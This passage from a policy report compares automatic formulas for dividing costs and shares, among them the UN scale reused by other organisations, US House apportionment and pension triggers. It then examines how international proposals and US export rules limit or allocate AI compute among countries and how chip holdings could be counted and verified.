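The UN has declined to update its scale automatically every year, but several other organisations adjust their own members' dues when the UN scale changes, with little debate. The United States has used a formula to reallocate seats in the House of Representatives among states since the 1930s, usually without a vote in Congress. Governments have also tied pensions and taxes to published statistics. In most of these cases politicians stopped bargaining over the shares, but some of the conflict moved to the total, the rounding rule or the data.

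### Organisations that borrow the UN scale

The Food and Agriculture Organization's (FAO's) *Report of the 203rd Session of the Finance Committee* (2025) contains a draft resolution that derives dues for 2026 and 2027 "directly" from the UN scale, with changes only for differences in membership. China, India and the United States sat on the committee, which endorsed the table of dues and sent it to FAO's Council and Conference for adoption. The committee paid more attention to the size of the budget, asking for a scenario that would keep total contributions at the level agreed in 2023.

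The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity went further and removed the second vote. Their budget decision for 2025 and 2026 adopted the old UN scale, but they included a footnote under which the new scale would apply as soon as the UN released it. On 3 February, about six weeks after the General Assembly adopted the new scale, the secretariat notified governments of their recalculated contributions (Convention on Biological Diversity, 2025).

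The secretariat had to adapt the table because the United States is not a party and the European Union is, with a fixed share of 2.5 per cent. The other parties had to cover the remaining 97.5 per cent of the budget, but their UN shares added up to only 78 per cent. Scaling them up in proportion would have raised China's share from 20.004 to about 25 per cent. But the convention has its own ceiling of 22 per cent, so China pays 22 per cent and nearly everyone else pays about 30 per cent more than their UN share. Japan's share rises from 6.930 to 9.022 per cent and India's from 1.106 to 1.440 per cent. The ceiling, which the United States negotiated for itself at the UN, saves China about $420,000 a year.

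The World Health Organization (WHO) dealt with an absent United States differently. It usually makes only tiny adjustments to the UN scale, removing Liechtenstein, which belongs to the UN but not to WHO, and adding the Cook Islands, Niue and associate members such as Puerto Rico. But in January 2025 the United States gave notice that it would withdraw. WHO's *Assessed contributions* (2025), a set of draft calculations, kept the American share at 22 per cent on paper and took the money out of the budget. If the other members had filled the gap, their bills would have been 28 per cent higher. Even when they use the UN scale, members therefore still have to decide who pays when a large contributor is missing.

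### China's objection at WHO

The new scale took effect at WHO at the same time as a planned 20 per cent increase in everyone's dues. The increase was part of a 2022 plan to raise dues to half of WHO's core budget by 2030–2031 (WHO, 2022). The draft calculations show the effects of the new scale and the increase separately.

| Member state | Dues in 2025 ($ million) | With the new scale only | With the new scale and the 20 per cent increase |
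|---|---|---|---|
| China | 87.6 | 114.9 | 137.8 |
| Japan | 46.1 | 39.8 | 47.7 |
| Germany | 35.1 | 32.7 | 39.2 |
| Brazil | 11.6 | 8.1 | 9.7 |
| India | 6.0 | 6.4 | 7.6 |
| Argentina | 4.1 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

China's bill was due to rise by $50.2 million, or 57 per cent, with $27.3 million coming from the new scale and $23.0 million from the general increase of 20 per cent. At WHO's Executive Board in February 2025, China was one of only two states to oppose the general increase, according to Health Policy Watch's *China’s 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today*. Its delegate cited the sluggish world economy. China's reported objection was to the general increase and not to the new scale, even though the scale added more to its bill.

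The scale and China's resistance were connected, but the scale may not have caused the resistance, because China had already stated its position on the increase. A state that accepts a larger share has more reason to resist a larger total. On China's old share, the 20 per cent increase would have cost it $17.5 million, about $5.5 million less than on its new share. WHO (2025) reported that the members approved the increase in May 2025 despite China's resistance.

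A settled scale does not keep states in an organisation either. Argentina has since left WHO too, according to EMPHNET's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly*, although its dues were set to fall by 18 per cent despite the general increase.

### A slower way to borrow

UNIDROIT, the International Institute for the Unification of Private Law, also starts from the UN scale but leaves much more for its members to decide. It sorts states into bands by their UN percentages and charges each band a fixed number of units. Its General Assembly must approve the classification by a two-thirds majority. A state then has a year to object, and if it loses the vote on its objection, it may withdraw.

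The members should have revised the classification in 2014, but they postponed the work to 2017 and then waited for the UN's 2019–2021 scale. According to a memorandum by UNIDROIT (2019), the delay led to large changes. Brazil's contribution was due to double, from €45,540 to €91,080, although its UN share had been close to the new level since 2013. Thirteen states would move up and 14 down, and the secretariat planned to ask those moving down to give up their reductions.

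The bands also weaken the link with capacity to pay. China (12.005 per cent of the UN budget at the time) and the United Kingdom (4.567 per cent) both paid €126,500. UNIDROIT gets little of the benefit of an automatic scale because its members can delay each update and contest their placement.

Governments bargain much less over shares at FAO, WHO and the biodiversity convention, largely because they have already done so at the UN in New York. A state that wants to pay FAO a smaller percentage would normally have to persuade the UN's Fifth Committee. Reusing the UN result saves a lot of work, but it also means that a change in the UN formula affects a state's bills in several organisations at once.

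### Seats in the US House of Representatives

The US Constitution divides House seats among the states by population and requires a census every ten years. Until the 1920s, each new division needed an act of Congress. Congress had usually enlarged the House after a census, so growing states could gain seats while few others lost any. By 1920 the House had 435 members, and many of them did not want it to grow further.

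The 1920 census was the first to find more Americans in urban areas than in rural ones. A new division of House seats would have taken some from rural states, and their representatives attacked the count. They argued that a census taken in January had recorded farm workers in the towns where they spent the winter. Some members also wanted to exclude immigrants who were not citizens. The old division stayed in force until Congress passed a new one, so rural states could keep their seats even if their representatives didn't win these arguments. Congress never passed a division based on the 1920 census, and the 1910 census determined each state's seats until the 1932 election.

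The Permanent Apportionment Act of 1929 reversed this default. After each census, the president would send Congress the population figures and the number of seats each state would get in a House of the existing size. That division would take effect unless Congress passed a different one. After the 1930 census, 21 states lost a total of 27 seats and California gained nine, without Congress passing another act. Congress had agreed to the procedure before anyone knew the 1930 figures, which probably helped.

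A rounding rule is necessary because states can't have fractions of a seat. Under the rule in use today, called equal proportions, every state first gets one seat. The remaining 385 go one at a time to the state with the highest priority number,

*P* / √(*n*(*n* + 1)),

where *P* is its population and *n* the number of seats it already has. An older rule, called major fractions, divides *P* by *n* + ½ instead. After the 1930 census both rules gave the same result, but after the 1940 census they disagreed about one seat.

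| Priority number, 1940 census | Arkansas, for a 7th seat | Michigan, for an 18th seat |
|---|---|---|
| Equal proportions | 300,797 | 300,472 |
| Major fractions | 299,906 | 300,349 |

The existing law used major fractions, which gave the seat to Michigan. Arkansas was safely Democratic and Michigan leaned Republican. In 1941 the Democratic-controlled Congress voted almost exactly along party lines to switch to equal proportions, and Arkansas kept the seat. Congress thus overrode its automatic procedure at the first census where the rounding rule mattered, although only one of the 435 seats was at stake. It has kept equal proportions ever since.

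Later disputes went mostly to the courts. In *Department of Commerce v. Montana* (1992), Montana challenged the rounding rule after losing one of its two seats. Its single district had about 800,000 people, compared with a national average of about 572,000. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the rule. The other major cases concerned the count:

- In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), Massachusetts had lost a seat to Washington State because the Census Bureau assigned soldiers and other federal employees abroad to their home states. The Court allowed the practice.
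- In *Department of Commerce v. United States House of Representatives* (1999), the Court ruled that federal law barred the use of statistical sampling to correct the population figures for dividing seats.
- In *Utah v. Evans* (2002), Utah objected to the Bureau's method of estimating how many people lived at addresses where it had failed to get an answer. The method gave a seat to North Carolina instead of Utah, and the Court allowed it.

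Very small differences in population can decide who gets a seat. In 2020, New York lost a seat that it would have kept with 89 more residents, and Minnesota kept its eighth by a margin of 26. The Census Bureau later estimated from a follow-up survey that it had overcounted Minnesota's population by almost 4 per cent and undercounted that of Texas by about 2 per cent, but the division of seats stayed the same. States now spend money encouraging their residents to take part in the census, and California spent about $187 million on this for the 2020 count.

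Politicians are also arguing again over whom to count. In 2020 President Trump ordered officials to leave out immigrants without legal status when dividing the seats. The Supreme Court dismissed a challenge as premature, and President Biden revoked the order before it had any effect. In August 2025 Trump called for a new census that would exclude these immigrants.

The 1929 Act nevertheless reduced the bargaining substantially. House seats have been reapportioned after every census since, and the 2020 census moved seven seats between 13 states without a vote. Each lawsuit typically concerns one seat and a specific question that a court can answer. The formula doesn't set district lines within states, and state legislatures still fight over those, sometimes several times a decade.

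### Why politicians bind themselves

In 1929, Congress gave up a power that its members could have used to protect their own seats. The political scientist Kent Weaver studied why politicians made similar choices in American social and economic policy. By the late 1980s, programmes with automatic inflation adjustments made up more than a third of the federal budget, even though without indexation politicians could vote for higher pensions before every election and take the credit.

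In *Automatic Government*, Weaver (1988) examined debates over indexation in six areas, including social security, income tax brackets, the minimum wage and congressional pay. He concluded that politicians often give up chances to claim credit because avoiding blame matters more to them. An automatic rule lets them allow an unpopular change without voting for it. A UN delegation could have the same motive, since a larger bill is easier to defend at home if a formula produced it than if the delegation negotiated the increase.

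Weaver (1989), in *Setting and Firing Policy Triggers*, wrote that governments also use automatic triggers to reduce conflict and to bind their successors. He warned that triggers often politicise the statistics behind them and make policy harmfully rigid.

Governments are tempted to undo a rule when it is about to impose losses. *The Politics of Automatic Stabilization Mechanisms in Public Pension Programs* (Weaver, 2011) compares rules in Canada, Sweden and Germany that cut benefits or raise contributions when a pension system is short of money.

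In Canada, a projected long-term deficit leads to higher contributions and a three-year freeze on inflation increases, unless ministers act to prevent it. Shortly before the first report under this rule, the government fired the chief actuary, Bernard Dussault. He said that finance ministry officials had pressed him to change his assumptions after early estimates showed that contributions needed to rise by 0.1 per cent of payroll. The government denied firing him over his findings. A consultant finished the report, using assumptions that some critics considered too optimistic, and found a small surplus. Later reports caused no such controversy, but by 2011 the rule had never had to impose a loss.

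Sweden's rule faced a harder test in 2008, when the pension system's reserve funds lost more than a fifth of their value. Under the rule, that loss would have cut pensions by about 3.3 per cent in 2010, an election year. The five parties that had designed the system agreed to average the value of the funds over three years. This made the cuts smaller at first and spread them out, but the parties refused to add tax money and kept the principle of the rule.

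Germany had less success. The Kohl government passed an automatic reduction for rising life expectancy in 1997 without the support of the Social Democrats, who abolished it after winning the 1998 election. They introduced a similar rule under a different name in 2004. Before the 2009 election, a coalition of the two largest parties suspended another planned deduction, so pensions rose by 1.1 per cent in 2008 instead of 0.46, at an estimated cost of €2.6 billion over two years.

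Weaver concludes from these cases that gradual weakening is a greater danger to automatic rules than outright repeal. Rules last best when the parties that adopted them continue to cooperate, when several institutions could block a change and when losses arrive slowly. Annual reviews keep each change small but sometimes fall just before an election, while infrequent reviews allow large losses to build up. UNIDROIT's experience with Brazil fits the point about infrequent reviews.

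Pension rules are probably easier to suspend than a scale of shares, because the cost of cancelling a pension cut falls largely on future contributors, many of whom can't yet vote. With a scale of shares, the states that would pay for a concession take part in the negotiation and have good reason to defend the formula.

### Do governments shade their income figures?

An automatic rule gives governments a reason to influence the statistic it uses. Weaver mentions widespread accusations that Argentina's statistical agency understated inflation, partly to reduce payments on inflation-indexed bonds. For national income, the best natural test is the eligibility threshold for the International Development Association (IDA), the part of the World Bank that gives grants and cheap loans to poor countries. Since 1987, eligibility has depended partly on whether a country's income per head is below a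 fixed threshold.

*The Effect of Aid on Growth* (Galiani, Knack and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 countries that had crossed that line from below. It found that aid as a share of national income fell by about 59 per cent on average, because other donors tended to cut their aid as well. A government close to the line therefore has a strong incentive to look slightly poorer than it is.

Kerner, Jerven and Beatty (2017), in *Does it pay to be poor?*, looked for signs of deliberate underreporting in the distribution of reported incomes around the threshold. Early figures from old printed editions of the *World Bank Atlas* showed a pattern consistent with underreporting, but only among countries that depended on aid. The heavily revised figures that the World Bank now publishes online showed no such pattern.

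This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak. The result is somewhat sensitive to leaving out individual countries, and a pattern in the data can't show that anyone altered a number on purpose. A simpler check for an unusual cluster of countries just below the line finds no evidence of manipulation. The difference between early and revised figures still matters for any automatic rule, because faster updates have to use early figures. If governments do manipulate their statistics, a rule that waits for revisions is safer than one that uses the first release.

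States also have much less incentive to understate their income under the UN scale than at the IDA threshold. A state with an income just below the threshold for relief might pay 0.1 per cent of the 2026 UN budget, or $3.45 million. Understating its income by 5 per cent in every year of both base periods would cut that bill by about 9 per cent, or $310,000 a year. The state would save more in total because other organisations copy the scale, but many governments would gain far more by looking creditworthy to lenders and investors.

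### Where bargaining fell and where it moved

| Case | What changes without a new vote | What remains in dispute | Bargaining over shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biodiversity convention | All shares, when the UN adopts a new scale | The budget total | Very little |
| FAO and WHO | Nothing, but members usually follow the UN scale | The budget total and who pays for absent members | Little |
| UNIDROIT | Nothing | The bands, the timing and each state's place | Some, with long delays |
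| US House | All seats, after each census | The count and, occasionally, the rounding rule | Much less than in the 1920s |
| National pensions | Benefits or contributions | Forecasts and whether to suspend a cut | Not comparable, but conflict returns when losses are large |

The cases differ most clearly in what happens when no decision is made. Under the 1929 Act and the biodiversity convention's footnote, shares update automatically, so a state that dislikes its new share has to persuade others to stop the update. Before 1929, and at UNIDROIT, it only had to help prevent a decision. But an automatic update offers limited protection if a simple majority can change it, as happened to Michigan in 1941.

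The stakes differ too. China's total contribution to the biodiversity convention was about $3.1 million in 2025, so its acceptance of an automatic update there is weak evidence of how it would react to one that cost it hundreds of millions. House seats are much more valuable, and their formula has survived partly because states that lose seats cannot leave the country and the courts can enforce the result. WHO's members can withdraw, and UNIDROIT's rules explicitly offer withdrawal to a state that loses its appeal.

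Who controls the data also matters. US states compete for seats, but a federal agency counts their people, so a state that wants a different number has to encourage participation or go to court. For the UN scale, much of the income data comes from the governments being billed, which may also contest it for political reasons, as in the 2024 dispute over territories. The risk that bargaining will shift to the statistics is therefore lower in the American case, although the federal government has its own partisan interest in the count.

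## How do existing rules and proposals divide or limit compute?

The main proposals for an international AI agreement limit how anyone may use compute, but do not specify how much each country may have. The closest real attempt to allocate compute by country was a US export rule issued in January 2025, which the government withdrew before companies had to comply.

### One threshold for everyone

Four of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares set numerical limits:

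- *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty
- Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025)
- *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which its author, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, has since revised
- *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues

The other four deal with verification and leave the limits open.

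| Proposal | Largest training run allowed (operations) | Size above which a run needs a licence or monitoring | Highest speed allowed (operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | 10^24 | 10^22 | – |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | – | – |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 |

The compute limits in the strictest and loosest bans differ by a factor of 1,000. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. The draft treaty would have prohibited that training run, while the two loosest proposals would allow one 250 times as large.

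All four apply the same thresholds in every country, as did an earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). Its cap would have banned AI systems above an agreed threshold but would not have limited the world's total compute.

A threshold of this kind does little to restrict a country's total compute. Suppose a state has a million H100s, the Nvidia chips commonly used as a unit of comparison, and runs them at half their maximum speed. They would perform about 5 × 10^20 operations per second, so in principle a run could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in a little over half an hour, and the state could then start another.

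The draft treaty sets equal limits but gives the United States and China more control over them. The two countries would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, each with a veto, and inspectors from both would have to approve every training run above 10^22 operations. The head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. The Council's members would also finance the organisation under a scale of assessments that they set themselves, but the draft's rules on training runs and on declaring chips contain no national quotas.

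### Proposals that come closer to quotas

Al Ramiah and colleagues also proposed limits on chip production. Governments of chip-producing countries would coordinate national quotas and divide them among their manufacturers, adjusting the quotas for risk, demand, existing stockpiles and geopolitical stability. A second set of quotas would limit how many chips each foreign buyer could import.

The proposal has two models for its production quotas. The US Drug Enforcement Administration sets binding quotas for manufacturers of controlled drugs, based on its own estimates of legitimate need. The members of OPEC, the oil producers' organisation, bargain over theirs. A compute agreement would probably be more like OPEC, because no agency has the authority to impose quotas on governments. Production quotas would also do little to determine who gets to use the chips, since one Taiwanese company,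 TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced ones.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggested letting a country import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of AI. This would decide which countries can import chips but not how many chips each one gets.

No published proposal seems to divide a global total of compute among countries by income, population or existing capacity, but two papers mention related ideas. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists redistributing AI development across and within countries as one possible use of compute policy. *LLM Harms* (2025) cites antitrust scholars who want "compute quotas" for dominant companies, based on the limits to how much radio spectrum one telecoms company may hold.

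### The US AI Diffusion Rule

In the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule. It extended controls on advanced AI chips to almost the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Members | Limit on imports of advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 partners, among them Britain, Japan, Taiwan and ten EU members | No national cap |
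| Second | Most other countries, among them India, Brazil, Poland, Israel and Saudi Arabia | 790 million units of performance per country for 2025–2027 |
| Third | China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes | Almost no access |

The unit was total processing performance, roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 989 × 16 = 15,824. The national cap was therefore

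790,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 50,000 H100s.

Every second-tier country had the same cap, so India could import no more than Malta. The Commerce Department set the cap without indexing it to income, population or the world's stock of chips. Because the cap was a fixed amount of performance, a country could have imported fewer chips as each chip became faster. Its share of the world's compute would also have shrunk as other countries built more.

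The cap also had large exceptions. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer each year did not count towards it. Companies that met security conditions could apply for separate allowances that rose on a fixed schedule, to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. A government could double its national cap by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls and security. The rule thus encouraged the country-by-country negotiation that a formula is supposed to reduce.

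One part of the rule did use shares. Large cloud companies from first-tier countries could get a general authorisation if they kept at least 75 per cent of their AI compute in the first tier and no more than 7 per cent in any one second-tier country. American companies also had to keep half of theirs in the United States. A company with a million chips could have put 70,000 of them in India, and one with two million could have put 140,000 there, without any new decision. These limits were percentages of each company's own total, so they did not define how much compute India should have.

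The tiers quickly became the main point of dispute. The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement because 17 of the EU's 27 members were in the second tier. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule. It argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. The caps were never applied, so they provide no evidence about whether governments would have accepted them for long.

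The administration then turned to individual deals. In November 2025 it authorised G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. Rules from January 2026 tie China's limit to US sales, allowing Chinese customers to buy up to half as many H200s, an improved version of the H100, as Nvidia sells in the United States, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*.

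The limit on H200 sales is a simple form of indexation, because China's allowance changes with American sales. But it is a poor guide to relative computing power, because American customers may buy fewer H200s as they move to newer chips, which would cut China's allowance even while American compute grows. The limit is also generous. AI Frontiers estimates that it could allow up to two million sales.

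### Allowances for companies

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposed a market in allowances for AI companies, modelled on carbon markets. Each year, a regulator would give free allowances to companies that use more than a set amount of compute. These companies would need allowances to run AI models for customers, but not to train them, since a cap on training might harm research. They could sell unused allowances or save them for later years.

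A company's allowances would be

*A* = *O* × *B* × *C*,

where *O* is its output, measured in operations, *B* is a benchmark for the power needed per operation, and *C* is an "assistance factor", normally 1. If the company actually uses *E* per operation, its allowances cover *A*/*E* operations. A company that uses 20 per cent less power than the benchmark could therefore perform 25 per cent more operations than its measured output, or sell the surplus. A company that uses 25 per cent more power than the benchmark would be covered for only 80 per cent of its output and would have to buy the rest.

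This formula is designed for a different problem from the one states would face under a global cap. It rewards efficiency and gives more allowances to companies that already produce more. It also does not fix the total. If every company doubled its output, the regulator would have to issue twice as many allowances unless it tightened the benchmark. Under a fixed global cap, states' allocations could not all grow at once.

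The assistance factor would probably attract lobbying. The regulator could lower it for companies that rely on fossil fuels, broke the rules in the previous year or behave like monopolists, and each of these judgements is open to dispute.

Bornstein and Bedi also modelled how much compute a company would use. Let *a* be the cost of an operation, *b* the market price of permission to perform one, and *k* a measure of how quickly performance improves with more compute. The company's best choice is

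*x* = (*k* / (*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k* + 1)).

With *k* = 1 and *a* = 0.01, the company uses 10 units of compute if there is no market and about 7 if permission also costs 0.01. The company's allocation does not appear in the expression. A larger allocation makes the company richer but doesn't change how much compute it uses, because any allowance it uses is one it can't sell. If states could trade compute shares, the original division might similarly affect who pays whom more than where the chips end up. However, the model takes the price as given, and governments may refuse to sell something they consider vital to their security.

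The simplest alternative is what carbon markets call grandfathering, where each company receives allowances for a fixed fraction of its past emissions. For states, that would mean allocating compute in proportion to existing capacity, which would largely preserve the present distribution.

Permits could also be auctioned. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) suggests using the revenue for audits and safety work in countries that lack the capacity for them. An auction needs no formula for allocating permits because they go to the highest bidders, but governments would still have to agree on how to divide the revenue. The article concedes that the carbon analogy is limited because compute is not itself a harm.

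### The EU's adjustable threshold

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and places extra duties on its developer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that Article 51(3) allows changes to this threshold but contains no formula for updating it automatically. The European Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which is faster than amending the law. In a study for the EU, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically.

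An automatic formula would be hard to choose, because two reasonable indices would move the threshold in opposite directions. The compute used to train the largest models has doubled about every six months, so a threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models should rise at the same rate, from 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 in two years. But better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year, according to figures in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). A threshold meant to cover a fixed level of ability should therefore fall to about 1.1 × 10^24 over the same period. The two results differ by a factor of more than 140.

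Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer the second approach for their own threshold. An expert panel would lower that threshold when a model used less compute than earlier models to reach a given score on a broad set of tests. This comes close to indexation, but the experts would still have to choose the tests and a safety margin.

### How compute is spread among countries

According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, three times its share of UN members' income. The United States also has about 75 per cent, and China 15 per cent, of the capacity in a 2025 database of large AI supercomputers from the research group Epoch AI, but the database covers only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of global capacity.

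More recent figures for China are lower. AI Frontiers puts American compute at 9 to 12 times China's. If the American share is 75 per cent, China's would be between 6 and 8 per cent. *How to Catch a GPU* cites Epoch AI's estimate that China owns 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 5.5 per cent. In a stock of 20 million, the difference between 5.5 and 15 per cent is 1.9 million chips.

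The estimates disagree partly because they count different things. Epoch AI's chip figures follow ownership, so a data centre that an American company runs in Ireland would count as American, but in a register by location it would be Irish. About 3.4 million of the 20.2 million chips belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. A state with few chips of its own may also rent many abroad.

The evidence for most other countries is much weaker. *LLM Harms* cites an estimate that Africa has less than 1 per cent of the world's AI compute. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) finds that the top four of the 56 countries on the Top500 list of the fastest supercomputers had 74 per cent of the listed capacity in 2023. The list has a long history and publishes performance figures, but participation is voluntary and many private AI clusters are missing. *An Evaluation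 Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) reports documented facilities rather than national totals, partly because a public supercomputer and a private training cluster provide different kinds of access.

The distribution of compute can also change quickly. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the largest American technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, about 2 per cent of US GDP. If China bought the full two million H200s, it would add more chips than the 1.12 million Epoch AI attributes to it now.

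### Counting chips

Governments can count chips more easily than the other possible measures of compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because few companies can make the chips and one training run can be split across many sites. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that frontier chips need, and only one makes the machines that print the chips' finest circuits.

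The draft treaty shows what a register might require. Within 120 days, each party would list every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, including the location, type and number of its chips, and then update the list at least every 90 days. It would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so a state could not hide chips by reporting them as scrap.

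A common unit is still necessary because chips differ. The draft treaty uses H100-equivalents, based on the same measure of processing performance as the Diffusion Rule. That measure leaves out other features that matter for AI, such as memory bandwidth. According to AI Frontiers, an H200 has about 32 per cent more processing power than China's best chip, the Huawei 910C, but 50 per cent more memory bandwidth. Shares measured only by processing performance would therefore understate the H200's value for tasks that depend on memory.

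Existing chips are harder to count than newly produced ones. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to specific companies, and *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that around a million may remain unaccounted for even after further work. That is about 5 per cent of the total, and nearly as many chips as China is estimated to hold.

The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* doubts that governments can verify AI limits at all, arguing that AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage". Tonnage was the basis of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited American, British and Japanese battleships in a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3. The objection is convincing for the abilities of AI systems, which no simple count can measure, but weaker for hardware. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that one advantage of compute for verification is that it can be quantified.

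Even if chips were counted exactly, two states with equal shares could build very different AI systems, because what a country can do with its chips also depends on innovations that a compute limit may not prevent. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading families of open AI models and found that a limit of eight H100s per developer would have ruled out only about half of them.

### Data centres, power and training operations

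Large data centres are visible from space, mainly because of their cooling equipment. Estimates in *How to Catch a GPU* show that smaller ones look increasingly like ordinary buildings.

| Size of facility (H100-equivalents) | Power | Outward signs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
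| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost none; it fits in a 12-metre container |

In one test, a program that classifies satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a state could hide a larger facility, and even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape detection.

Electricity records help find large sites but do not show what the computers are doing. An AI data centre draws steady power all day, as do cryptocurrency mines, chemical plants and other kinds of data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other computing for AI training. Power is also a poor unit for shares, because a state with more efficient chips would get more computation from the same amount of power.

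The operations used in training are the hardest to verify. EU regulators have relied on developers' own figures, as did US regulators under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Inspectors could check these figures by rerunning parts of a declared training run and showing that the data centre had too few chip-hours left for an undeclared one. Scher and Thiergart point out that this requires a computing facility that both sides trust with their secrets.

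Chips could also count their own operations. The H100 already has performance counters, but its designers built them to find faults, not to resist tampering by the owner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Until then, an agreement could limit how many chips a state holds much more reliably than how many operations it performs.

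## What changes when the formula grants a right to compute instead of a bill?

Every UN member wants its own percentage of the budget to be small. If the percentages determined how many AI chips a state may hold, every member would want a large one. Many rules that help a state in the UN scale would therefore hurt it in a compute scale.

A formula that reduces poorer states' share of a bill would also reduce their share of a right to compute, to the benefit of richer states. Suppose governments applied the current UN table to a cap of 20 million standard chips, so that each percentage point was worth 200,000 chips. India would get 221,000 chips, about a third of the 631,000 that its income alone would give it, because the relief for low income per head lowers its UN share. Germany would get 1.14 million chips instead of 904,000, because its UN share is larger than its share of total income.

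### How each rule turns round

| Rule | Effect on a UN bill | Effect on a compute share |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 22 per cent | Saves the largest payer money at others' expense | Limits the largest holder and gives the excess to others |
| Floor of 0.001 per cent | Makes the smallest states pay a minimum | Guarantees them at least 200 chips |
| Ceiling of 0.01 per cent for the least developed countries | Protects eight states from higher bills | Limits those states to 2,000 chips each |
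| Relief for low income per head | Lowers poorer states' bills | Takes chips away from poorer states |
| Deduction for external debt | Lowers the bills of indebted states | Takes chips away from indebted states |

If a larger share meant more compute instead of a larger bill, the United States, which insisted on a lower ceiling in 2000, would have good reason to want a high ceiling or none. The smallest states, which have gained each time the UN lowered its floor, would want a higher floor. Bangladesh would try to escape the ceiling for the least developed countries.

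To help poorer states, a compute formula would have to reverse the sign of the relief. If *T* is the average income per head and *y* a poorer state's own, its income share *s* would become

*s* × (1 + 0.8 × (*T* − *y*)/*T*),

and the states above the average would give up the extra chips. The debt deduction would probably have to go. It would cut Mozambique's allocation by almost half, and it is hard to see why a state should have less computing power because it owes money abroad.

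### What governments would want to misreport

A government gains by understating its national income under the UN scale, but it would usually gain by overstating it under a compute scale based on income. Iran asked the UN in 2024 for an exchange rate that made its income look smaller, and for compute it would presumably ask for one that made its income look larger. Lebanon would want to keep the market exchange rate that the UN rejected. A government that sets its own official rate could raise its income in dollars without falsifying statistics, by refusing to devalue while prices rise.

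Population is an exception. A state with below-average income per head gains from a higher population count under both systems, because it looks poorer per person.

If both formulas used the same income data, a state that exaggerated its income would also raise its UN bill, but the higher bill would deter very little exaggeration. If a state with 1 per cent of both the UN budget and the compute cap overstated its income by 5 per cent, it would pay the UN about $1.7 million more a year and could hold 10,000 more chips. It would gain if permission to hold a chip were worth more than about $170 a year. For comparison, Bornstein and Bedi put the price of one H100 at $30,000. Peacekeeping assessments and dues to other organisations would raise the break-even point, but probably only to a few hundred dollars.

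States would have a reason to check each other's figures, because any chips one state gained by exaggerating would come out of the others' shares.

### Oil quotas as a precedent

OPEC members have long bargained over quotas, each wanting a larger one. In the 1980s a member's quota depended partly on its oil reserves. *Market gives OPEC opportunity to improve oil reserves data*, in Oil & Gas Journal, reports that five members together raised their stated reserves by 237 billion barrels between 1984 and 1988, including 85 billion in Saudi Arabia in a single year. It gives the pursuit of higher quotas as one explanation. The timing fits, although some members may also have been correcting estimates that were too low. In *OPEC's reserves reflect politics*, Tippee (2010) wrote that linking quotas to reserves encourages members to overstate their reserves, and that members seemed to be jockeying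 again.

OPEC+, which adds Russia and other allies to OPEC, has agreed to something much closer to an automatic formula. In November 2025 its ministers decided to have each member's production capacity assessed every year as the basis for output targets from 2027, according to Argus Media's *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025). EnterpriseAM reports that every member's quota would be the same percentage of its capacity. A US consulting firm would do most of the assessments, but Russia, Venezuela and Iran objected to the firm and got separate arrangements.

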